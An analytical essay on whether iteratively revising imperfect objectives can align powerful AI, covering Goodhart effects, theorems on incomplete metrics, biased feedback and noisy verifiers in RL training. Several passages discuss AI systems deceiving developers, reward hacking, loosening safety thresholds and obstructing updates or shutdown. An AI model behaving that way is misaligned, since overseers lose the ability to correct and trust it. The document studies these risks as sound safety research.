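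Yudkowsky also argues that greater intelligence would not correct the problem. When a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail, and training can use those failures to correct the belief. But if its goal differs slightly from what its designers want, training does not correct the goal as long as the system does well on the cases they test. The system may therefore come to understand the world better without getting any closer to the intended goal.

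He concludes that an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the raters' rewards would kill them. Besides biased raters, this requires optimisation strong enough to find the outcomes that the raters overrate most, and those outcomes have to be lethal. With weaker optimisation, the same bias might only produce answers with bad citations. People could also correct an error regular enough to describe compactly, like the extra kilogram on a scale, provided they have an independent way to detect it.

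### An attempt with no second try

Even if all of a metric's faults were visible and it was learned from unbiased raters, people could not refine it if the first serious error killed them. Yudkowsky claims that AI will reach a level of capability at which a misaligned system could kill everyone, so developers will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system that capable. If he is right, the premise that no early error is fatal is false.

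He does not claim that the problem is impossible. Given a hundred years and unlimited retries, he thinks people would find out which ideas work. He also grants that developers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems. But he worries that this information won't carry over, because some problems may come back after a patch, and others won't appear until AI is dangerous.

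One such problem is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, as Yudkowsky supposes, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AI systems have started to deceive their developers. Researchers could try to produce the late problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict what those problems will be, produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

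Christiano agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He expects researchers to learn a lot from them, since they already have toy models of alignment failures. They can also study deception in advance, and later problems matter only if they solve it, at which point they can study those too. He also disputes that AI will leap drastically from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system while its intelligence gradually increases.

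A made-up example shows how both of them could be partly right. Suppose twenty problems would each be fatal on the critical try, and developers have an independent 90% chance of solving each one in earlier work. Their chance of solving all twenty is about 12%. If the chance for each problem is 99% instead, the chance of solving all twenty is about 82%. Learning beforehand makes an enormous difference in this example, but even a great deal of it may not be enough.

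Christiano shares one of Yudkowsky's concerns about refinement. People usually solve technical problems because failures force them to. He argues that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

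### A theorem about fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state part of the pessimistic case mathematically. They study objectives that score an agent only by the outcomes it produces. The agent understands its environment and follows the plan that scores highest on the metric.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of agent. One knows nothing about its environment or what its designers want, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other understands its environment very well but optimises an arbitrary objective, so it may change the world in ways that are terrible for people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the levels these two agents achieve.

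The main theorem says how much information about the designers' true preferences a metric must contain to keep performance above the threshold. Written out, it is

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{v} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-v}\right].$$

*I* is the amount of information in bits, and *V* is the threshold. The much smaller number *v* is the average true value that comes from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. *p* is the highest probability that a capable agent would have of achieving any single outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might be in. A small *p* makes the requirement so large because the designers don't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, so they have to specify many alternatives.

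If *V* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.001, the part in brackets is about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the metric must contain at least 4 billion bits. That is only half a gigabyte, but each time raters say which of two outcomes they prefer, they provide at most one bit, so they would have to make about four billion comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent would need far more information, millions or billions of terabytes. They base this on a rough guess that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. Picking out a safe outcome takes much less information if a reasonable share of outcomes are safe.

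The theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one outcome is terrible would reveal nothing about outcomes almost identical to it. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second theorem in which the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The paper argues that the requirement would still be enormous, but its argument uses a case in which the result of each action is certain and an agent that can achieve one outcome in a group can achieve all of them. If a group contains many different outcomes and only some are achievable, the agent has more chances to reach the group, and the requirement could be much smaller.

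A third theorem is more favourable to rough metrics. However little information the designers can provide, there is some metric that an agent can optimise to a limited degree and do better than if it acted in ignorance, provided that some of the best ignorant plans turn out better than others. So a metric too crude for a very capable agent could still be useful to a constrained one.

These results don't cover an objective that people keep revising, because the theory assumes that designers set the metric once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to do better, but leave the question of when it would prevent catastrophe to future work. They grant that designers can typically patch a particular failure once they have identified it. In their example, an agent that manages the software of an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing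 outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. Designers who notice this can penalise it, but they can't list every failure of this kind in advance.

Revision probably also removes much of the reason the theorem's requirement is so large. Designers who watch an agent at work can judge the outcomes it pursues, instead of specifying a huge number of alternatives beforehand. Watching only helps if they can see the failures and survive them. The theorem comes closest to supporting the pessimists when designers refine a metric on weak agents, stop revising it, and then let a much more capable agent optimise the final version.

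### Replies that try to save the loop

One general reply is that refinement works to varying degrees, because fields differ in how fast and accurate their feedback is and in how many attempts they allow. If the software executive halved the share of faults that developers silence, about 100 hidden faults would remain after ten rounds instead of 200. This reply also weakens Wentworth's advice about where to direct effort. Most technical progress comes from iteration, so researchers may achieve more by working on problems where feedback is poor than on those where there is none.

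Researchers can also restate a hard problem so that it allows trials. For example, they may want an AI to report what it knows when people can't check its answers. Nobody can safely practise on a superhuman system, but researchers can propose a method for a simplified case and look for a counterexample, and they lose very little if the method fails. They can also build test systems with known faults and see whether their methods find them. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, provides feedback too when it makes hidden faults visible enough to correct. These approaches provide some of the missing feedback, but they depend on the simplified problem being similar enough to the real one, which Yudkowsky doubts.

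The most direct reply to Wentworth is Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, which defends gradually correcting a roughly corrigible AI. Wentworth is sure this would fail, but Harms thinks nobody has shown that it would.

Harms thinks a sudden jump in capability is possible but not inevitable, and that paranoid observers might notice one in time to shut the system down. He worries more that people don't know exactly what corrigibility is. But he considers it a much simpler target than human values, and he thinks an AI could help people understand it without manipulating them. They could run its philosophical writing through several paraphrasing programs, then give the result to a group of sceptical philosophers and researchers. He accepts that training an AI to look corrigible rewards some behaviour that only looks corrigible, but says it also rewards real corrigibility. He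 argues that other fields have made progress despite similarly stubborn problems.

Wentworth mostly rejects that last claim. When people can't observe something directly, they look for something observable that seems to be evidence of it, and he thinks they usually misunderstand how the two are related. They may not even know which way the evidence should change their minds. He thinks fields that make progress have some way around this problem, such as a market where enough customers can recognise a bad product, and that fields without a workaround mostly stand still or fake their progress.

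This seems too pessimistic as a general rule. Early thermometer makers had no customers who could recognise a wrong temperature, but they still found many of their errors by comparing different instruments. Harms has less to compare, because most of his tests measure the behaviour of the same AI that people have trained to pass them.

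## The case that refinement works only under certain conditions

Someone can accept most of the examples against refinement and still expect it to work when the people doing it meet certain conditions. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete metric eventually does harm in a wide range of cases, and that a person who keeps revising the metric can avoid the harm if some further assumptions hold. The proofs don't show whether real designers meet those assumptions, but they make it clearer what to check.

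### A metric that leaves things out

In the model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list *s* of their values. The target is a utility function *U*(*s*), which rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the cost *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The person can't change the world directly and relies on a powerful optimiser, which needs a metric. The metric includes only *J* of the *L* attributes. The optimiser moves gradually through feasible states until the metric reaches its maximum, and the person knows nothing else about the path it will take.

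Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and content diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore include only revenue and engagement quality in the metric.

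Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the state settles, every unnamed attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, which would raise the metric.

The harm need not start at once. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the old story of Soviet nail factories that officials judged by the number of nails they made. If a factory starts out making giant, useless nails, switching to a smaller mould produces more nails of a more useful size. Harm becomes possible once no changes are left that improve both number and quality, so that making more nails means making them too small or weak. The essay argues that most real systems are already at that point, because everyone quickly agrees to changes that have no downside. Even then, pushing for more nails may help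 for a while if the factory was making too few.

According to the essay, the same metric can also be safe for one decision and unsafe for another. Buying more machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails, so that number is a fine guide to how many machines to buy. It is an unsafe guide to choosing the shape of the mould, because the shape also affects the size of the nails, which the metric doesn't measure.

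### When a fixed metric costs an arbitrary amount

Theorem 2 states when this kind of harm has no limit. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. Optimising any incomplete metric will eventually bring utility down to *u* or below, provided that an unnamed attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every *u* and every such metric exactly when the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

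is compact for every *u*. Here that amounts to saying that the set has no gaps at its edge and doesn't stretch to infinity. Loosely, if someone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than *u*. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, because each further gain in a named attribute is worth less, or costs more of the others.

Neth's example of happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*) shows why the floor matters. Optimising *x* alone ends at a total of about 4.25, with *y* at its floor of zero. If *y* could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, about −95.7. The metric, *x*, would barely change, because the limit on resources keeps it below 4.33.

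The theorem's condition can also fail. Neth gives a case in which resources limit *x* + *y* to 5, utility is *x* + 2*y* and the metric is *y*. Each extra unit of *y* means giving up one unit of *x*, which still raises utility by one. Because this trade-off never gets worse, raising the metric never lowers utility.

He has two objections to using Theorem 2 as a general account of how metrics fail. First, the theorem shows that harm would follow if the floors were low enough, but they might not be. Second, it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although metrics can do damage even then. If we rescale the total of happiness and beauty to run from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states, the metric misleads as badly as before, but the theorem no longer applies.

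Neth proposes two simpler conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best state has at least one attribute that the metric omits above its floor, so optimising the metric misses the best outcome. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimisation then eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. These conditions seem closer to how metrics usually fail, since few failures are unlimited. They also don't require exact numbers for utility.

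### An illustration with four attributes

To predict when a metric will start to mislead, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute *i* as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

An attribute's sensitivity is roughly the utility that a person gains by spending one more unit of resources on it. Moving resources from an unnamed attribute with low sensitivity to a named one with high sensitivity therefore increases the person's utility.

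This illustration uses made-up starting values and the same constraint as the content example. There are four attributes, none of which can fall below zero. Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with utility 16. The metric includes the first two attributes, and the optimiser makes room to raise them by lowering the other two equally. An attribute with value *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*).

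| Each named attribute | Each unnamed attribute | Metric | Utility | Sensitivity, named | Sensitivity, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.07 | no limit |

Utility rises until the sensitivities are equal, at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls. The metric rises throughout, so it is a good guide to utility for most of its range, but its value alone doesn't show when utility starts to fall. Choosing a different pair of attributes would not have helped in the long run, because optimising any two of the four ends at 14.1.

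Actual Balance fails in this example, since a state with only one unnamed attribute at zero can be worth as much as 17.3. Utility still ends below its starting point because optimisation takes both unnamed attributes to zero. So Neth's condition guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it.

### What updating can guarantee

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at everything that has happened so far and either sends the optimiser a metric, which may be new, or switches the optimiser off. For their results on updating, they keep the compactness condition and also assume that *U* is concave and *C* is convex. Roughly, this means that as an attribute grows, extra units of it don't become more valuable or easier to produce.

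According to Proposition 3, the best choice for a person who wants a guarantee against the worst possible optimiser is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Such an optimiser could slightly raise an attribute named in the metric while enormously lowering one that isn't. The metric would improve even if the change did more harm than good, and this could happen in any interval, however short.

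The guarantee is better if the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. It may lower community well-being to raise revenue, but only as far as the extra revenue requires. Efficiency seems a reasonable assumption for many optimisers, although it excludes sabotage and careless damage.

In Theorem 3, the person names the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities and gives the optimiser a metric that values them as *U* does, treating the unnamed ones as if they stayed at their current values. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, anything an efficient optimiser does to raise this metric also raises utility. In the illustration, lowering one unnamed attribute from 7 to 6.9 frees 1.39 units of the budget of 100, enough to raise a named attribute from 1 to about 1.55, for a net gain of about 0.45. For small moves like this, the gain is roughly proportional to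 the distance moved, while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of the distance, so the gain exceeds the error if the moves are small enough.

Proposition 4 applies this to the timing of updates. If the optimiser's speed stays below ε and the person updates the metric every δ units of time, the state can't move further than εδ between updates. Utility is guaranteed to rise throughout the interval if every state within that distance of the starting state lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3. The person can then choose new attributes and repeat the process.

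The speed limit has to apply to all the attributes, including unnamed ones. In the last stretch of the illustration, from (7, 7, 1, 1) to the end, the metric rises by only 0.14, but the unnamed attributes lose 2 points in total. Someone who limited only how fast the metric rises would miss this loss.

Proposition 4 doesn't guarantee the best outcome, because its guarantee no longer applies once the *J* + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. At (4, 4, 4, 7.21), for example, three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity and the metric can include only two. Utility is 19.2 and could still improve, but the optimiser might take resources from the third attribute when it should take them from the fourth. The neighbourhood also shrinks as the sensitivities approach one another, so a person who updates at fixed intervals loses the guarantee slightly before the tie.

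The procedure in Proposition 5 does reach the optimum, but it requires a much stronger assumption, that the optimiser holds every unnamed attribute fixed. The person names the most and least sensitive attributes, lets the optimiser trade one against the other, and repeats. In the illustration, the person could first name the first and third attributes. These share 50 units of the budget, so the optimiser moves both to 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. The person then names the second and fourth, which also move to 5, and utility reaches 20. In general, utility keeps rising from round to round unless all the sensitivities are equal. Because *U* is concave and *C* is convex, a feasible state that uses all the resources and has equal sensitivities is optimal.

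The state of the world converges here, but the metric never comes to match the target, and each metric in the illustration includes only half of what the person cares about. If the optimiser stopped holding the omitted attributes fixed, optimising the last metric would move the system away from the optimum again, so the person would have to keep revising the metric or switch the optimiser off.

A more recent result from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, fits with this. They prove from five axioms, including limited resources and an evaluation that covers only finitely much, that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They call this "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug." If they are right, nobody should expect refinement to produce an incomplete metric that is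 safe to leave alone. Refinement can still help, though. In the illustration, every incomplete metric neglects something, but a person who changes the metric in time raises utility from 16 to 20.

### The conditions

Besides an optimiser that wastes nothing, the model yields four conditions for refinement to work.

1. The person reads the current trade-offs correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume this, since the person in Theorem 3 chooses attributes by their true sensitivities. They leave limits on human rationality to future work.
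2. Updates arrive fast enough. They assume a limit on the optimiser's speed, and Proposition 4 proves that a small enough distance between updates is sufficient.
3. Damage is reversible. They don't list this as an assumption, but they build it into the model. Whatever state the optimiser has reached, it can still get to the best feasible state by any new metric it receives.
4. The optimiser doesn't obstruct updates. They assume this too, and stress that the whole approach depends on it.

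The proofs therefore show that refinement leads to gains if the conditions hold, but they leave open whether anyone can meet those conditions and whether refinement always fails without them. The illustration gives a sense of how much each condition matters.

### Misreading the trade-offs

Suppose the person values the last two attributes at half their true worth. At the start, the named attributes have a sensitivity of 0.5, and the person sees the others as having about 0.04 when the true figure is 0.07, so the person still picks the right pair. But at (5, 5, 5, 5) the person still thinks the first two deserve more resources, and keeps going until the system reaches about (6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16). The trade-offs look balanced there, so the person has no reason to change anything, however often the metric comes up for revision. True utility at that point is 19.0.

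That is about three-quarters of the possible gain, which many designers would accept. If the bias is larger, and the person values the last two attributes at a seventh of their worth, the process ends at (7, 7, 1, 1) and utility returns to 16. With an even larger bias, the person would have been better off not starting. Whether biased refinement is worth doing depends on the size of the bias and on how much there was to gain.

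Neth's objection to this condition is that anyone who could measure how the target responds to each attribute would hardly need a metric. He adds that the person would have to be able to measure every attribute, because any of them might belong in the metric at some point, and that the optimiser in Proposition 5 has to hold constant some attributes that perhaps nobody can measure.

The objection seems right about Proposition 5 but somewhat too strong about Proposition 4. To choose which attributes to name, the person only needs to know which ones currently matter most, and people can often judge this without precise measurement. The managers of a website might be unable to quantify community well-being but still notice that it has become a more urgent problem than revenue. They would still need a way to include well-being in the next metric, though, and Neth's point is hardest to answer here.

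Including every attribute in the metric would not remove the problem. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend the model to metrics that include every attribute and rise with each of them but weigh them differently from the target, a case Neth had suggested studying. The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, strong enough optimisation of some metric of this kind leads to utility of η or less if and only if some point on the frontier has utility of η or less.

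Their example is an AI system that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its designers train it to optimize for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. It could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. In the four-attribute illustration, (10, 0, 0, 0) is on the frontier and is worth only 10. A metric that includes all four attributes can therefore lead to a worse result than the 14.1 reached by naming only two.

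The theorem shows that such a metric exists, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to choose it. Cross and colleagues say this clearly, and they say the same of another result, about metrics that almost always agree with the target. However small the permitted disagreement, they can construct a metric that stays within it but gives its top score to the worst possible state. They add a very narrow spike to the target at that state, and they admit that the resulting metric is not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which metrics a training process tends to produce.

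These results also concern a metric that designers check once, before deployment. The restaurant's owners could revise their metric when customers complain, but they would need to weigh the complaints against the extra meals. If they made the same mistake there as in the original metric, the revision would reinforce it.

The illustration may also make biased refinement look too safe, because its trade-offs change smoothly and a moderate misjudgement lowers the result by only about a point. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a situation in which a slight error does much more harm. An agent passes through an intermediate goal, which is useful only as a way to reach a final goal worth a large reward *M*. After reaching the final goal, it spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the metric mistakenly gives the intermediate goal a reward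 of *M*/20. The agent can get a higher average score by staying there and collecting that reward repeatedly than by going on to the final goal, so it never does what its designers wanted. The example seems to depend on both a reward that the agent can collect repeatedly and a real goal that it can reach only rarely.

An agent could help the person work out the trade-offs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the optimiser receives information only through the metrics that the person sends. Marklund and colleagues, whose theorems cover objectives that nobody revises, suggest that an agent could also ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure about, and learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. This would make the first condition easier to meet, as long as the agent knows what it is unsure about and the designer can answer.

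### Late, irreversible or obstructed updates

In the illustration, checking late does little harm when the other conditions hold. A person who checks in time stops at 20. One who checks late, at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), has 19.5 and can turn back by naming the other two attributes. Even someone who first checks at (7, 7, 1, 1), after losing everything gained since the start, can get to 20.

Turning back requires the damage to be reversible, which is probably the least realistic assumption in the model. A website can change its ranking formula in an afternoon, but the users who left because of the old formula may not come back. If the last two attributes can fall but never recover, a delay that would otherwise be a nuisance permanently limits the late person to 19.5 and the very late one to 16.

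Neth's own suggestion, to stop when things get worse and then build a better metric, requires less knowledge than Proposition 4, because the person needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling, not any sensitivities. In the illustration this would work almost perfectly, because the person would stop just after (5, 5, 5, 5). But Neth notes that in practice the effects of optimisation may take time to appear. If the fall in utility became visible only once the state had reached (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the person would stop with utility at 19.5.

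He also raises a problem of attribution that the model leaves out, since in the model only the optimiser changes the world. Suppose a school's results get worse during an epidemic. Its new metric may be doing harm, or it may be helping while the epidemic does greater harm. If the school drops a metric whenever results fall, it will sometimes abandon a good one, and it could also keep a bad one because something unrelated is improving the results.

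The fourth condition is rarely a problem for ordinary metrics, though people whose pay or status depends on a metric may resist changing it. It matters much more for AI, because an AI system that pursues a metric may have a reason to prevent people from replacing that metric. Neth reports some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks getting AI systems to accept being switched off is arguably more tractable than constructing the best metric for every state. This seems right, because getting them to accept it is a single problem rather than a new one at every update.

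Cross and colleagues worry that a system which maximises a metric could try to get around a correction, and that a process might run away without warning. They would therefore prefer designs that don't maximise at all, such as quantilisers, which pick an action from the top few per cent rather than the very best one. This reduces both the optimisation pressure on the metric and the system's incentive to protect it, but the system performs somewhat worse. If an optimiser blocks every update after the first, the metric stays fixed, and in the illustration utility ends at 14.1 even if the person knows exactly what should change.

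## Whether repetition removes the error

Repeated correction removes noise under fairly mild conditions, but it does not remove a constant bias. For simple procedures, we can calculate exactly how much error the bias leaves.

### Noise and bias in a simple search

Stochastic approximation is a way of finding the best setting of something from noisy measurements. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) credits it to Robbins and Monro, who introduced it in 1951. To see how it works, imagine an engineer adjusting a dial. The best setting is 0 and the loss at setting *x* is *x*²/2, so the slope of the loss at *x* is *x*. The engineer gets a noisy reading of the slope in each round and moves the dial against it:

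$$x_{t+1} = x_t - a_t(x_t + w_t).$$

Here *w* is the noise and *a* is the size of the step.

The dial converges to 0 if the steps add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, as with steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the steps shrink too fast, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the starting error remains, even without noise. If the steps stay at 0.1, the dial keeps fluctuating around 0 by about 23% as much as the readings do. Taking an average is a special case of this method, with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is why the mean of the bathroom scale's readings settles down.

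*Second-Moment Stochastic Approximation Methods* (2026) gives an example in which every reading of the slope is too high by a constant *b*. There is no noise, the steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the dial starts at 0, which is already the best setting. Working through the rounds gives

$$x_t = -b\,\frac{t}{t+1}.$$

The dial moves to −*b*/2 after one round and −0.9*b* after nine, and it converges to −*b*. The procedure therefore moves the dial from a perfect setting to one that is wrong by the size of the bias. At −*b* the true slope and the bias cancel, so the engineer reads a slope of zero and has no reason to move the dial.

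More general results agree with this example. *Asymptotic Bias of Stochastic Gradient Search* (2017) shows that a search using biased slopes converges to the vicinity of the best points but not to the points themselves. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (2019) gives a limit on the remaining error after *n* rounds, which is of order

$$c_0 + \frac{\log n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

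The second term falls from about 0.46 after 100 rounds to 0.014 after a million, while *c*₀, which comes from the bias, stays the same. (This is an upper limit, so a bias may do less harm than the formula allows.)

Biased feedback can still be worth using. *On Biased Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2019) points out that a biased estimate with little noise can have a smaller total error than an unbiased but noisier one. Suppose a designer can afford either 10 unbiased audits or 1,000 user ratings that are too high by 0.3 on average, and individual audits and ratings both have a standard deviation of 2. The typical error is 0.63 with the audits and 0.31 with the ratings. With ten times the budget, it falls to 0.20 with the audits but only to 0.30 with the ratings. Cheap, biased feedback is therefore most useful early on, and a designer who keeps refining with it will eventually do worse than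 one who pays for audits.

### A learner that excludes the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, gives each one a probability, and shifts probability towards those that predict the data better. The learner can become certain of one hypothesis even if none of them is true. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that the probability concentrates near the hypothesis closest to the truth. This kind of result goes back to Berk in 1966. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the truth does. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the result needs further assumptions.

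For instance, a learner might assume that a rater approves either 50% or 90% of answers and consider the two equally likely. The rater actually approves 75%. After 100 judgements, 75 of them approvals, the learner favours 90% by about 47 to 1. After 1,000 judgements in the same proportion, the odds are about 50 quadrillion to 1. The learner has become more certain of a number that is wrong by 15 percentage points.

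The hypothesis that best predicts the data may also be a poor one for the designer's purpose. Suppose raters give long answers extra credit, but a reward model is built to attribute every judgement to the quality of the answer. The best-fitting hypothesis will be that length is part of quality, and more judgements will only strengthen it. The designer could add a hypothesis that raters are biased towards length. But the judgements alone can't show whether raters overvalue length or long answers really are better, so the designer would also need some answers whose quality is known independently.

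### Choosing the highest scores

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, choosing the highest scores also selects for favourable errors, and a simple formula gives the size of this effect. If the target *T* and the noise *N* are independent and normally distributed, the expected true value of an option that scores *m* is

$$E[T \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_N^2}\, m,$$

where *M* = *T* + *N* and all values are distances from the average. With a target variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the fraction is 1/1.25, so 80% of any gain on the metric is real. If people average ten independent readings of each option, the noise variance falls to 0.025 and about 98% of the gain is real. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same model and give the correlation between metric and target, which here is 0.89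 for a single reading.

The improvement to 98% requires the errors in the ten readings to be independent. If a mistake that all the readers make about the same option accounts for 0.2 of the noise variance of 0.25, ten readings raise the real share of the gain from 80% to only 83%, and a million would raise it hardly any further. Shared mistakes seem to be common among AI judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automated checking, cites one in which nine leading AI models were worth only about two independent votes.

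### When a few errors are enormous

If errors have heavy tails, so that very large ones are fairly common, searching through more options can make the chosen one worse.

For example, suppose the true worth of options is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a metric overrates one option in every thousand by 10 points but scores the rest correctly. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 options yields a true worth of about 2.3 on average, because the sample usually contains no overrated option. A sample of 1,000 usually does contain one, and it gets the highest score regardless of its true worth, so the average falls to about 1.4. Averaging repeated readings wouldn't help, since each reading overrates the same option. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the problem gets worse as the search widens, because a wider search keeps finding larger errors.

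El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate how selective people can safely be in cases like this. When the target has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law (a common kind of heavy tail), choosing more selectively first raises the true value and then lowers it sharply. They roughly estimate that a metric with a 0.9 correlation to the target is safe for picking about the top half of the options, while safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This result applies only to errors with heavy tails.

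The same problem can affect RLHF. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping to limit the damage from an imperfect reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's errors have light tails, loosening this penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true value. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. A policy can do this by very rarely producing an answer that the reward model enormously overrates, because such rare changes add little to the penalty.

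Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic, but it means that the training achieved nothing, not that it did harm. They tested actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common elsewhere.

### Verifiers that make random mistakes

A more detailed theory exists for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers, for example by running the model's code on a set of tests. This program, the verifier, is the metric. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rate or Fate?* whether such mistakes only slow learning or also change where it ends up.

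Their answer depends on Youden's index,

$$J = 1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN},$$

where FP is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts and FN is the share of right answers that it rejects. *J* is also the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, *J* is 0.5. With 0.6 and 0.5, it is −0.1, so a wrong answer is more likely to earn the reward than a right one.

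They study a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model produces a group of answers and the verifier gives each one a score of 1 or 0. The method subtracts the group's average score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. On average, right answers score 1 − FN and wrong ones score FP, so the difference between them is *J*. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, *p* changes over time according to

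$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the scores. Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as *p* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* determines the direction:

- If *J* is above 0, wrong answers become rarer and the model's accuracy approaches 100%.
- If *J* is 0, there is no systematic change.
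- If *J* is below 0, wrong answers take over and accuracy falls towards zero.

A model that never produces a right answer can't improve in any of these cases, since there is nothing to reinforce.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random mistakes affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, provided *J* is positive. They say that training with a verifier whose *J* is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This matches their equation when the model is right half the time, which gives almost exactly half the speed for verifier error rates of 0.2 and 0.3. But the delay grows as the model improves. By their formulas for the late stage of training, cutting the model's error rate to 1% takes about 4.6 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and cutting it to 0.01% takes about 46 times as long. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore never reach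 the predicted end point.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python code. They had the model write eight answers to each of 10,239 training problems and randomly flipped some of the verifier's verdicts. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

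| False positives | False negatives | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

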